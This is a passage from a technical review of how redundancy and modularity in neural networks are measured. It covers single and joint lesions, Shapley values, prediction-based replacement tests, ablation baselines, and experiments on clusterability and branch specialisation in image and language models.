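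Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that lesioning one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they lesioned a channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. No single lesion lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, a lesion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

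The largest fall in accuracy among 365 classes, each with 200 test images, will partly reflect chance. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, and the largest falls were smaller, so chance can't explain the whole effect. The bed detector probably has no copy that can fully replace it.

They also removed groups of units, adding to the group at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random groups had a negligible effect. But this kind of search tends to miss copies. If a class depends on two identical channels and either is enough, removing one does no damage, so the search would not favour it.

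When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with channel-wise dropout in the last convolutional layer, single lesions there reduced accuracy on individual classes much less than they did without dropout, while lesions in the layer before it reduced accuracy more. The number of channels in the last layer that responded to recognisable things also fell sharply, which would be unexpected if dropout had produced copies of detectors such as the one for beds. Dropout seems to have spread information about each class across many mixed channels, which makes single channels less important without making them copies.

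Meyes and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, conclude that neither the size of a neuron's activation, nor its selectivity, nor the damage from lesioning it is enough to establish its importance. They lesioned random groups of units in small convolutional networks. In the network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy fell most for sevens and least for threes, although the two digits were equally easy to separate in the original images. They suggest that the network may use less of its capacity for threes or represent them more redundantly, but the lesions can't show which explanation is correct.

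Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided lesions because removing one of several neurons that perform a vital function may have little effect, making the function look unimportant. They added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises the average class selectivity of the units. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing test accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

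These results show that a network can classify images well with few class-selective units, but not whether the selective units in an ordinary network have copies, because the penalty produces a different network. Removing units from a trained network and training a network without them can have very different effects. In *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), removing certain blocks from trained convolutional networks lowered accuracy by 0.35 on a simulated genetic task, while training the same architecture without them lowered it by only 0.04. The networks trained without the blocks had learned to obtain the missing information from their normalisation layers.

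### Lesioning units together

Two units that can replace each other give themselves away when both are missing. The test requires three lesions, of unit A, of unit B and of both:

interaction = loss without both − loss without A − loss without B

Suppose the two units together support a sub-task worth 1:

| How A and B support the sub-task | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
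|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are copies, and either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| They work independently, and each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

*ApproxBrain* (2026) applies the same formula to a simulated nervous system whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. For two neurons in a circuit that controls walking, the interaction was −0.89, because removing either one alone destroyed the behaviour. For 24 random pairs elsewhere, it was exactly 0, because none of those neurons had any effect on walking. An interaction of 0 can therefore mean that two units work independently or that neither does anything.

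Other researchers interpret the sign of the interaction differently. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes pairs of features in a model of cell biology for which removing both had less effect than the sum of the two single removals. The formula above gives a negative interaction for these pairs, but the study treats it as redundancy. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025), a study of language models, also labels negative values redundancy and positive values synergy. The sign also flips if a study subtracts levels of performance instead of losses. Comparing the three separate losses is safer than relying on the label.

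#### What a positive interaction means

Two units with a positive interaction can substitute for each other, but they need not be copies. If a network can recognise a car from either its tyres or its windscreen, the tyre and windscreen detectors will have an interaction of +1 even though they respond to different things.

Measuring accuracy can also show an interaction where none exists. Suppose a network scores "car" 3 points above "truck" on an image, and a tyre detector and a windscreen detector each add 2 points to this lead. Removing either detector alone cuts the lead to 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both cuts it to −1, so the answer is wrong. The interaction on this image is therefore +1 in accuracy but 0 in the lead, because removing both detectors loses 4 points, the sum of the two separate losses of 2.

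Measuring the lead removes this error, but the test still cannot distinguish copies that share the signal from independent units. If both units were tyre detectors and each still added 2 points, the figures would be the same. Joint lesions may therefore miss the copies that dropout is most likely to produce.

Interactions also vary between inputs. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured them for 184 pairs of neurons in one language model and 43 in another. For each prompt, it compared the sum of the interactions with the shortfall that the effects of single neurons did not explain. The two were only weakly correlated (0.20 and 0.18), and it concluded that the interactions were mostly noise. An experiment on image classifiers would need to average over many images and repeat the test on random pairs.

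#### From pairs to clusters

The formula also works for groups of units if A and B stand for whole subclusters. In the earlier 12-channel layer whose copies were split between clusters, every pair of clusters has an interaction of +1, although each cluster looks unimportant on its own. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* includes an exploratory analysis of how modules depend on one another, but Hod and colleagues lesion only one subcluster at a time.

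Testing pairs of channels within a cluster may not be enough. If four channels are copies and any one is sufficient, lesioning two of them does no damage, so all six pairs have an interaction of 0 and the channels look unused. The damage appears only when all four are lesioned.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests all 64 combinations of six neurons involved in a language model's use of "an" before a vowel. It measures damage by KL divergence, which is larger the further the model's output probabilities move from their usual values. Removing any one neuron left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. The study describes the neurons as partly able to replace one another, although they contribute unequally.

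Testing every combination of channels becomes impractical as layers get wider. A layer of 8 channels has 28 pairs and 256 subsets, while a layer of 64 has 2,016 pairs and about 18 billion billion subsets.

An approach that needs fewer runs is to lesion the whole cluster and then restore one channel at a time. If the channels are copies and one is enough, restoring any of them brings the function back. If all of them are needed, restoring one has no effect. For eight channels, this takes nine runs, plus eight more to lesion each channel alone.

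*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) provides a formal basis for combining the two approaches. It distinguishes AND gates, where all inputs are needed, OR gates, where any input is enough, and ADDER gates, where the effects add up. It proves that disrupting connections in an intact model can recover complete AND gates but not complete OR gates. Restoring connections in a disrupted model can recover complete OR gates but not complete AND gates, and both methods recover ADDER gates. An experimenter who uses only lesions will therefore tend to overlook redundancy.

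*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backups by measuring what a component contributes once others are missing. On a well-studied language task in GPT-2 small, this method ranked a backup above another component at least 94% of the time, compared with 60% to 75% for rankings based on single lesions.

### Shapley values

Another way to deal with combinations is to average over them. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, do this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. For a network with n units, the value of unit i is

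φᵢ = (1/n) · sum over all sets S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of such sets of the same size)

V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working. Unit i's contribution is the average rise in performance when it is added, taken over all orders in which the units can be added.

Two units that are interchangeable in every combination get equal credit. If either of two copies can support a sub-task worth 1, the one added first gets the full credit, so each gets 0.5 on average. With eight copies, each gets 0.125. Lesioning one copy at a time would give every copy zero credit.

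But Shapley values don't distinguish copies from complementary parts. If both units are needed, whichever is added second is credited with the full 1, so each averages 0.5, the same as two copies or two independent halves. The difference between a unit's Shapley value and its single-lesion loss does distinguish these cases. In the table, it is 0.5 for copies, 0 for independent halves and −0.5 when both units are needed, which is half the interaction in each case.

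*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) offers a score that does separate these cases. It uses random patterns of lesions and checks which units are still working when the network answers correctly. A unit scores 1 if it is present in every successful pattern, and 0 if it is present in half of them, as an idle unit would be. When two units are both needed, each scores 1. When either of two copies is enough, each is present in two of the three successful patterns and scores about 0.08, barely more than an idle unit, assuming that all patterns are equally likely at the start. Looking at both copies together still distinguishes them from idle units, because they are never both missing when the network succeeds.

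Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

Computing exact values would require testing every subset of filters, so they estimated the values by removing filters in random orders. In a smaller network, plain sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter. An adaptive method, which concentrates on filters whose place among the top 100 is still uncertain, needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. They also stopped removing filters in each random order once performance fell below a threshold, and counted the remaining contributions as zero. This saves time but may undervalue copies, because removing a copy often lowers performance only after many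 other units have been removed.

Ghorbani and Zou also tested dropout by training two SqueezeNets to classify faces, one of them with dropout of whole filters at a rate of 0.5. The dropout network's Shapley values were closer to zero, and it tolerated the loss of its most valuable filters better than the other network did. It also tolerated losing almost half of its filters when the least valuable were removed first. Ghorbani and Zou presume that dropout encouraged redundancy, though mixed channels like those in Zhou and colleagues' network might produce the same pattern. Even with dropout, removing the top 30 filters destroyed the network's performance, so the remaining filters could not compensate for their loss.

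### Replacing a unit with a prediction

Lesions measure what happens when a unit's signal disappears, but the definition of redundancy concerns whether other units could supply that signal. A replacement test checks this directly:

1. Record the activity of every unit in the layer on one set of images, and fit a linear regression that predicts the chosen unit from the others.
2. On new images, overwrite the unit's activity with the prediction and measure the network's performance.
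3. Measure performance again with the unit's activity set to a constant.

If performance holds when the regression's prediction replaces the unit's activation but falls when a constant does, the unit is redundant but not prunable, because the network depends on its signal and other units in the layer also contain it. If performance falls in both cases, the unit carries information that the network uses and the regression can't recover. If performance holds in both cases, the unit is prunable, and only the accuracy of the prediction shows whether it is also redundant.

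This test finds both kinds of copy that joint lesions miss. Two tyre detectors that each add 2 points to the lead for "car" will look independent when lesioned, but replacing one with a prediction from the other changes nothing. The balanced pair with outgoing weights of 50.5 and −49.5 is a more extreme case. If both copies have an activation of 1, the correct output is 1. Lesioning either copy alone causes an error of about 50, but lesioning both causes an error of only 1, so the interaction is −99, as if each unit were indispensable. Replacing either copy with a prediction from the other leaves the output unchanged.

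The test also detects weak signals that have little effect on a correlation. In the earlier example of two units that carry brightness plus and minus a tyre signal, the best prediction of the second unit is 0.9 times the first. If this prediction replaces the second unit, a later unit that subtracts the second from the first receives a tenth of the first unit, which is mostly brightness, instead of the pure tyre signal. The test would detect this damage even though the prediction explains 81% of the second unit's variance.

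In a convolutional layer, the regression can predict a channel's activation at each position from the other channels at the same position, using the same coefficients everywhere. The regression should be linear, because a more flexible one could make even a unique tyre detector look redundant. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely, so a flexible enough predictor could reconstruct nearly any unit, if necessary by identifying what is in the image and computing the feature again.

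The test has two versions for a cluster. Predicting one channel from the cluster's other channels shows whether the cluster contains copies, while predicting all its channels at once from the rest of the layer shows whether anything outside the cluster could replace it.

### What to put in place of a unit

A lesion sets the unit's activity to some value, usually zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the network. Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 on every image. It carries no information, but the next layer may depend on that 5, so setting the channel to zero could do great damage, while setting it to its mean does none. In the replacement test, the regression would predict the constant 5 perfectly, so comparing the replacement with a lesion to zero would wrongly identify the channel as carrying information the network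 needs.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a unit's activity into its mean and the variation around it. Zeroing removes both, while mean replacement removes only the variation. A third option, resampling, replaces the unit's activity with its activity on another, randomly chosen image. This keeps the unit's usual range of values but may give the next layer misleading input, such as a tyre detector's response to a car when the network is processing a photograph of a frog.

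Li and Janson call the two kinds of harm deletion, which removes information about the image, and spoofing, which inserts false information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. On a language task in GPT-2 small, the damage from this constant for the median component was 11% of the damage from zeroing, 33% of the damage from mean replacement and 18% of the damage from resampling. They argue that the rest of the damage from each method is entirely spoofing, so most of a typical component's apparent importance in that experiment came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

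In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing channels with their means did more damage than setting them to zero, possibly because many channels are inactive on most images, which makes zero a more common value for them than the mean.

Setting a unit to zero and setting it to its mean have similar effects when that mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two methods across several language models. The damage from one correlated with the damage from the other at between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models with means near zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. A channel's activations after a ReLU are never negative, so any channel that is sometimes active has a positive mean. Image classifiers may therefore be more like GPT-2 than the other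 five models.

Dropout also changes the effect of zeroing. A network trained with dropout learns to treat zero as a missing signal, so Li and Janson expect zeroing to measure deletion accurately in such a network. In a network trained without dropout, a zero may act as false information. This complicates comparing regularised and unregularised VGGs, because zeroing could do more damage in the unregularised ones even if both contained the same number of copies.

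### Normalisation and later layers

Lesioning one channel can disturb the whole next layer if the network uses batch normalisation, which at test time subtracts from each channel an average stored during training. Suppose a channel in the next layer usually receives a total input of 10, of which 4 comes from the lesioned channel. After the lesion it receives 6 on average, but the network still subtracts 10. The result averages −4 instead of 0, so the ReLU may silence the channel on most images. Replacing the lesioned channel's output with its mean avoids this, as does recalculating the stored averages after the lesion.

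The effect of a lesion also depends on which weights are set to zero. If only a channel's incoming weights and bias are zeroed, batch normalisation still subtracts the channel's stored average and divides by its standard deviation. With a stored average of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, the lesioned channel outputs a constant 2 instead of 0. Hod and colleagues avoid this by setting the outgoing weights to zero as well.

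Morcos and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation tolerated lesions better than networks without it and had less class-selective channels. Two networks with the same dropout and weight decay can therefore respond differently to lesions if only one uses batch normalisation.

Later layers can also mask the effect of a lesion. In language models, researchers have often seen other components apparently compensate for one, which they call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later units always oppose an earlier one in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition, without anything new switching on. They varied the strength of the signal in four language models and measured the contributions of 81 later units or directions. Of these, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, 52 by opposing it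 and 16 by reinforcing it.

Such a counterweight can look like redundancy. Suppose unit A contributes 10 to an output and a later unit subtracts 30% of that, leaving 7. Lesioning A lowers the output by 7, and so does lesioning both units. Lesioning only the later unit raises the output from 7 to 10, a loss of −3. The interaction is therefore 7 − 7 + 3 = +3, although neither unit is a copy of the other. The rise in output after one of the single lesions hints at a counterweight. The evidence for counterweights comes from language models performing a simple true-or-false task, and it is uncertain how common they are in image classifiers.

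### A sequence of tests for one cluster

Together, these methods suggest an order for testing a cluster that already looks important or coherent. Each test should measure accuracy for each class and how far the correct class's score exceeds that of the next-highest class, because overall accuracy can hide small effects and large effects limited to a few classes.

1. Lesion the whole cluster and compare the damage with that from random groups of the same size in the same layer.
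2. Lesion each channel separately.
3. Lesion the whole cluster again and restore one channel at a time.
4. Replace each channel with a prediction from the other channels in the cluster.
5. Replace the whole cluster with predictions from the rest of its layer.

The table below shows the results expected for a cluster of eight channels, assuming that the cluster has one function and that the replacement values cause no harm of their own.

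| The eight channels | Lesion all | Lesion one | Lesion all, restore one | Predict one from the other seven | Predict all from the rest of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, any one enough, none elsewhere | Function lost | No damage | Function returns | No damage | Function lost |
| Copies that share the signal, none elsewhere | Function lost | An eighth lost | An eighth returns | No damage | Function lost |
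| Copies, with many more elsewhere | Small loss | Very small loss | Very small gain | No damage | No damage |
| Different parts, all needed | Function lost | Function lost | Nothing returns | Function lost | Function lost |
| Different parts whose effects add up | Function lost | About an eighth lost | About an eighth returns | Up to an eighth lost | Function lost |
| Different detectors, any one enough | Function lost | No damage | Function returns | No damage | Function lost |

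The first and last rows give the same results in every column, but the predictions in step 4 differ in accuracy. The other seven channels predict a copy almost exactly, but they predict a detector of a different feature only to the extent that the two features occur together in photographs. A test set with some photographs that show tyres without windscreens, and others that show windscreens without tyres, would make the difference clearer.

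If step 1 does little damage but step 5 does a lot, the predictions have probably inserted false information. If step 1 does damage but step 5 does none, the network needs the cluster's signal, but the rest of the layer also contains it. If neither step does damage, the cluster may be idle, or another cluster may be able to compensate for its loss. Lesioning the cluster together with each of the others in the layer in turn would help distinguish these possibilities.

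For eight channels, steps 1 to 5 require 26 runs through the test images, not counting the random groups, while testing every combination of lesions would require 256. The first two steps should use both zero and mean replacement, since a result that appears with only one may come from the replacement value. Running the sequence on VGGs trained with each combination of dropout and weight decay would measure how many copies each regulariser produces.

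## Tests on networks whose modules are known or imposed

Nobody knows beforehand which sub-tasks an ordinary image classifier performs or where in the network it performs them. Some researchers have therefore designed tasks with known parts and checked whether a network's clusters match those parts. Others have forced a network to divide into clusters and then looked for specialisation.

### Two images in one

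Filan and colleagues built "halves" datasets by squeezing two handwritten digits to half their width and placing them side by side. In one version, both halves show the same digit, which is also the label. In the other, the digits are random and the label is their sum modulo 10, so a 7 next to a 5 has the label 2. They expected networks trained on sums to be more clusterable, because different neurons could process each half before the network combined the results. They built similar datasets from pictures of clothing, adding class numbers instead of digits.

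The two versions also differ in redundancy. A network can read the label from either half when the digits match. When the digits are random and all equally common, one digit gives no information about the sum, so a network that lost every neuron for the left half would be right only about 10% of the time.

Side-by-side digits don't suit convolutional networks, because their filters slide across both halves. Filan and colleagues therefore made "stack" datasets for these networks, which put the two images in separate input channels, like the green and blue channels of a colour picture. Each cell below gives the average n-cut of the trained networks, the average for their shuffled versions and, in brackets, how many of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles.

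| Images and label | Halves, unpruned | Halves, pruned | Stack, unpruned | Stack, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, matching | 10.04 / 10.10 (2) | 8.92 / 9.04 (3) | 10.70 / 10.68 (0) | 10.35 / 9.97 (0) |
| Digits, sum | 9.87 / 10.31 (5) | 8.46 / 9.18 (5) | 10.55 / 10.58 (1) | 10.23 / 10.02 (0) |
| Clothing, matching | 9.78 / 9.92 (4) | 8.45 / 8.80 (4) | 10.70 / 10.70 (0) | 10.33 / 10.11 (0) |
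| Clothing, sum | 9.88 / 10.25 (5) | 8.64 / 9.05 (5) | 10.52 / 10.57 (3) | 9.95 / 9.99 (0) |

In the fully connected networks, the sum task widened the gap between trained and shuffled networks in all four comparisons. But it lowered the n-cut itself only for digits. For clothing, the networks trained on sums had a slightly higher n-cut than those trained on matching pairs.

The effect was weaker in the convolutional networks. The sum task lowered their n-cut by 0.12 to 0.38, but only four of the 20 networks trained on sums had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. One reason may be that the graph of a convolutional network leaves out the input channels, so it can't show whether a channel in the first layer takes input from one image or the other.

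Even the clearest result in the table is ambiguous. For pruned networks trained on digits, the sum task increased the gap from 0.11 to 0.72. But dropout increased the gap almost as much on ordinary single digits, from 0.30 to 0.90, without changing the task. A gap of this size therefore doesn't show that different parts of a network handle different parts of the task.

### Clusters that respond to one side

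To look more directly at what the clusters do, Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks on the digit sums and clustered them in all four of their usual ways. For each neuron in the first layer, they calculated the correlation between its activity and the brightness of each pixel across the test images, which gives a picture of the pixels it responds to. They then averaged these pictures over each subcluster, first reversing the signs of some so that neurons responding in opposite directions to the same pixels would not cancel out.

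Almost all the averaged pictures showed a preference for one half of the image, while those for random groups of the same size showed much less. This is some of the best evidence that the clusters correspond to parts of a task, because the parts were known beforehand and the pictures came from real test images instead of optimised ones. However, Hod and colleagues present it as an illustration and don't report a measure of the difference.

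The result is also less surprising for weight clusters than it may seem, because the graph of a fully connected network includes the input pixels. A neuron with strong weights from the left-hand pixels will tend to be in the same cluster as those pixels. The clustering shows where each neuron gets its input, but it does not show that the cluster recognises a digit.

Neurons that prefer the same side can still be redundant. Eight neurons that respond to the left half might each detect a different stroke, or they might all detect the same one. Averaging their pictures can't reliably distinguish these cases, and reversing signs makes a neuron and its exact opposite look alike.

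The division into sides should not continue through the whole network either. Hod and colleagues describe how a network could add the digits once it has recognised them. A layer of 100 hidden neurons has one neuron for each possible pair, with a weight of 1 from each of its two digits and a bias of −1. A neuron's activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both its digits are present and 1 − 1 = 0 if only one is. This layer would be highly specialised, because each neuron is the only detector of its pair, but it would not contain a left or a right module, because each neuron needs input from both sides. The trained networks had 256 neurons per hidden layer, enough for two copies of all 100 detectors, but Hod and colleagues did not establish whether the networks used this method.

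### Tasks with less obvious boundaries

Filan and colleagues initially thought modules might form because different regions of a network process different kinds of input. To test this, they mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical white lines, which the network had to count. If each kind of image had its own region, networks trained on the mixture should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either kind alone.

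They didn't. The table gives the average n-cut of pruned, fully connected networks.

| Training images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| Lines only | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Both, with each class containing both kinds | 7.96 | 6.93 |
| Both, with separate classes for each kind | 8.26 | 7.78 |

The clusterability of networks trained on either mixture fell between that of networks trained on digits and that of networks trained on lines, with and without dropout. Filan and colleagues caution that the line pictures are artificial and that networks trained on them with dropout reached a test accuracy of only 30%. The experiment can't rule out separate regions, because the n-cut might fail to detect them. But it shows that a task made of two unrelated parts needn't produce a more clusterable network than either part alone.

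A mathematical task gave a more positive result. The network had to calculate 512 polynomials from two numbers, x and y. Each polynomial was a different sum of terms chosen from 1, x, y, xy, x², y², x²y, xy² and x²y². Every term other than the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so a network could calculate each term once and reuse it. Without a regulariser, all five networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles (9.81 against 10.19 before pruning, and 8.01 against 9.30 after).

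L2 regularisation increased the gap before pruning from 0.38 to 1.75. On ordinary digits, networks trained with it had a slightly higher n-cut than their shuffles. Its effect on clusterability therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture. Filan and colleagues did not check whether any cluster calculated a particular term, so the polynomial results show only that the connections were divided.

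### Clusters chosen before the network has learned anything

In another experiment, Filan and colleagues imposed clusters on the networks before training. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the starting weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and those between neurons with different tags by 0.6, which kept the average size of the weights unchanged. They then trained the networks as usual.

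After training on digits and pruning, these fully connected networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffles and 8.88 for networks with ordinary starting weights. Their accuracy was no lower. The task was the same, and the tags were assigned without reference to any image, yet this produced a much larger fall in n-cut than any of the specially designed image datasets did. A clean division between clusters may therefore be a remnant of the starting weights. (The method worked much less well in convolutional networks, which after pruning had a higher n-cut than their shuffles.)

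Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, kept up the pressure throughout training. They assigned the neurons on either side of a weight matrix to clusters and measured

clusterability = sum of squared weights within clusters / sum of all squared weights

With four equal clusters, a random matrix scores about 0.25, and a matrix without connections between clusters scores 1. The training loss rewards a high score:

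total loss = prediction error − λ · clusterability

Golechha and colleagues used equal blocks of neighbouring neurons as clusters. They had first tried spectral clustering, which gave a better starting division, but the advantage disappeared during training. They applied the method to small image classifiers, a one-layer transformer that performs modular addition, and the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma.

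Such a division is quite easy to impose. In a small version of Pythia, clusterability with four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. The modular addition transformer became completely clusterable in every component and still solved its task. An analysis of its embeddings (the numbers that represent each input) suggested that it used the same algorithm as an ordinary network, despite its very different structure.

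#### Testing clusters one at a time

To test for specialisation in the CIFAR-10 classifier, Golechha and colleagues measured accuracy on each class in two ways. An "OFF" test lesions one cluster and leaves the others working. An "ON" test leaves one cluster working and lesions all the others in its layer. Together, the tests reveal more about redundancy than ordinary lesions:

| Accuracy on a class with only this cluster working | Accuracy with only this cluster lesioned | Likely explanation |
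|---|---|---|
| High | Low | No other cluster can replace it, though it may contain copies |
| High | High | Other clusters can do the same work |
| Low | Low | It supplies one of several necessary parts |
| Low | High | The class makes little use of it, or others can cover for its loss |

A network that gives the same answer to every image can distort the ON test, as it can class range. If that answer is "ship", accuracy on ships is 100%. Counting how often the network wrongly answers "ship" would expose this.

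Some clusters in the network trained with the clusterability loss were specialised by these tests. One was both sufficient and necessary for classifying trucks, for example. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) had cited such results as evidence that the loss produces clusters specialised by class, but it didn't test a network trained without the loss. The 2025 study did, and found that arbitrary blocks of neurons in that network were specialised to a similar extent, so the loss hadn't caused the specialisation.

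This control also matters for clusters found by an algorithm. Serving mainly one class does not show that a cluster is a module if any group of 16 neurons from the same layer does something similar.

After fine-tuning on chemistry questions, neither the clustered nor the ordinary Gemma model had clusters that specialised in particular kinds of question. The clustered model also performed worse.

The results for GPT-2 are contradictory. Golechha and colleagues measured redundancy between clusters directly, by counting how many of four clusters could each handle an example correctly on its own. According to the main text, usually only one or two could in the clustered model, while three or four often could in the ordinary one, which would mean that the clusterability loss reduced redundancy. But according to an appendix, the chart of these results counts the clusters that fail. If so, three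 usually succeed in the clustered model, and the loss increased redundancy. Another result, in which single clusters of the clustered GPT-2 failed on 80% of examples, fits the main text better.

#### Smaller circuits without more specialisation

The clusterability loss appeared to make circuits smaller. A circuit is the part of a network needed for a particular function. Golechha and colleagues found the circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by repeatedly removing connections that contributed nothing to performance, then counted the remaining weights. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the clustered network, and the difference ranged from 33% to 90% across classes.

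Clustering can shrink a circuit even when the clusters don't divide the classes between them. In a constructed example, a layer has 16 inputs and four clusters, and recognising cars requires one neuron from each cluster. In the ordinary network, each of these neurons reads eight inputs, so the circuit has 32 connections. In the clustered network, each neuron reads only the four inputs in its own cluster, so the circuit has 16 connections, but all four clusters still contribute equally to recognising cars.

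Golechha and colleagues doubt that the loss made circuits smaller merely by removing connections. They calculate that only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, or 0.37%, run between clusters, and conclude that the circuits were reorganised. But that count appears to be wrong, because a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, divided into four equal clusters, has 3,072 weights between clusters and 1,024 within them. The 2024 paper's chart also shows circuits of no more than 1% of the network, or about 2,700 weights. There are therefore about as many weights between clusters as in an entire circuit, and suppressing them might explain much of the reduction in circuit size.

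Circuit size is also a poor measure of how many copies of a detector a network has. If several detectors are identical and any one of them is enough, the procedure can remove the rest without affecting performance, leaving one detector in the circuit regardless of how many the network had.

These results apply only indirectly to clusters of channels, because the clustered layer in the CIFAR-10 network was a fully connected layer of 64 neurons. It was also the only clustered layer, so the layer before it could pass information about every class to every cluster, and the layer after it could combine all the clusters' outputs. Dividing a single layer may not be enough to make the clusters specialise.

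### Branches in vision networks

Some architectures keep groups of channels apart for longer by placing them in branches, which are sequences of layers that receive no input from parallel branches until their outputs are joined. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe what forms in these branches when training does not assign them a function.

The first two layers of the original AlexNet had two branches because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. One branch developed detectors for black-and-white stripes and edges, and the other developed detectors for broad areas of colour. The same division appeared when researchers retrained the network, split the first layers of other architectures in two, or trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. This consistent difference suggests that the branches specialise rather than duplicate each other's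 detectors.

InceptionV1 has four parallel branches in each of its nine blocks. In one block, a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons contained all 30 detectors for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes. If each detector independently had a one-in-five chance of being in that branch, the probability that all 30 would be there is less than one in 10²⁰. In the preceding block, a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons contained all nine detectors that distinguish colour from black and white. These figures probably overstate the evidence, since the researchers apparently chose the categories after looking at the neurons, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

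These branches also use larger filters than their neighbours, which might suit them to certain features. Voss and colleagues reply that filter size alone doesn't explain why the large-filter branch specialises in colour in one block and curves in the other, since the two blocks are adjacent and have similar features.

Treated as a cluster, the curve branch is specialised, because the layer has no other curve detectors. It is unclear whether the branch's units are redundant with one another. Detectors for circles and spirals are not copies of each other, but a linear combination of other units might reproduce some of them. Voss and colleagues did not lesion the branches or test whether their units could be predicted from one another.

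They also suggest that the division branches make visible exists in ordinary networks too. In versions of InceptionV1 whose first two convolutional layers have no branches, they used the absolute values of the weights between these layers to calculate the main patterns in how channels connect. The strongest pattern separated colour detectors from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate coarse patterns from fine ones. This supports clustering by weights, which uses much the same information, but neither method can distinguish copies of a filter from different filters.

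The specialisation here is by visual feature, and tests based on classes can miss it. Golechha and colleagues tested for specialisation by image class or type of question, and acknowledge that their clusters may specialise at a different level.

### From separate connections to separate functions

Branches are completely separate until they rejoin, while the clusters in an ordinary network exchange most of their signals. This difference fits Béna and Goodman's finding that structural modularity generally guarantees functional specialisation only when the modularity is extreme. In their small, controlled networks, specialisation also required separable features in the environment and emerged more readily when the network had few resources. The digit sums have separable features, but a wide layer isn't short of resources and has more room for copies.

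In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) choose a function and look for the weights it needs, rather than dividing a network and asking what each part does. They keep the trained weights fixed and learn a mask that switches individual weights on or off, so that the remaining network performs the chosen function. If the masks for two functions select different weights, the functions are separate, even if their weights are scattered across many clusters.

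They found that common networks often fail to reuse the same weights when a function is needed in more than one place. This resembles redundancy but isn't always the same. In the halves task, a fully connected network needs to recognise a 3 on either side, and it may learn a separate detector for each side. The two detectors do the same job, but when the digits are random, neither one's activity can be recovered from the other's. Lesioning either would do damage that the other couldn't compensate for.

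Like circuit size, masks can hide redundancy, because a mask that keeps as few weights as possible will keep only one of two exact copies.

Few of these experiments address the effect of regularisation. Filan and colleagues varied dropout for the mixtures of digits and lines, and L1 and L2 regularisation for the polynomials, but they measured only how cleanly the connections divide. Hod and colleagues looked at what the clusters respond to in the halves networks but didn't compare regularisers. Neither Golechha and colleagues nor Voss and colleagues compared networks with and without dropout or weight decay. The halves task would suit such a comparison, because the researcher knows which half each detector should serve and could count its copies under each regulariser.
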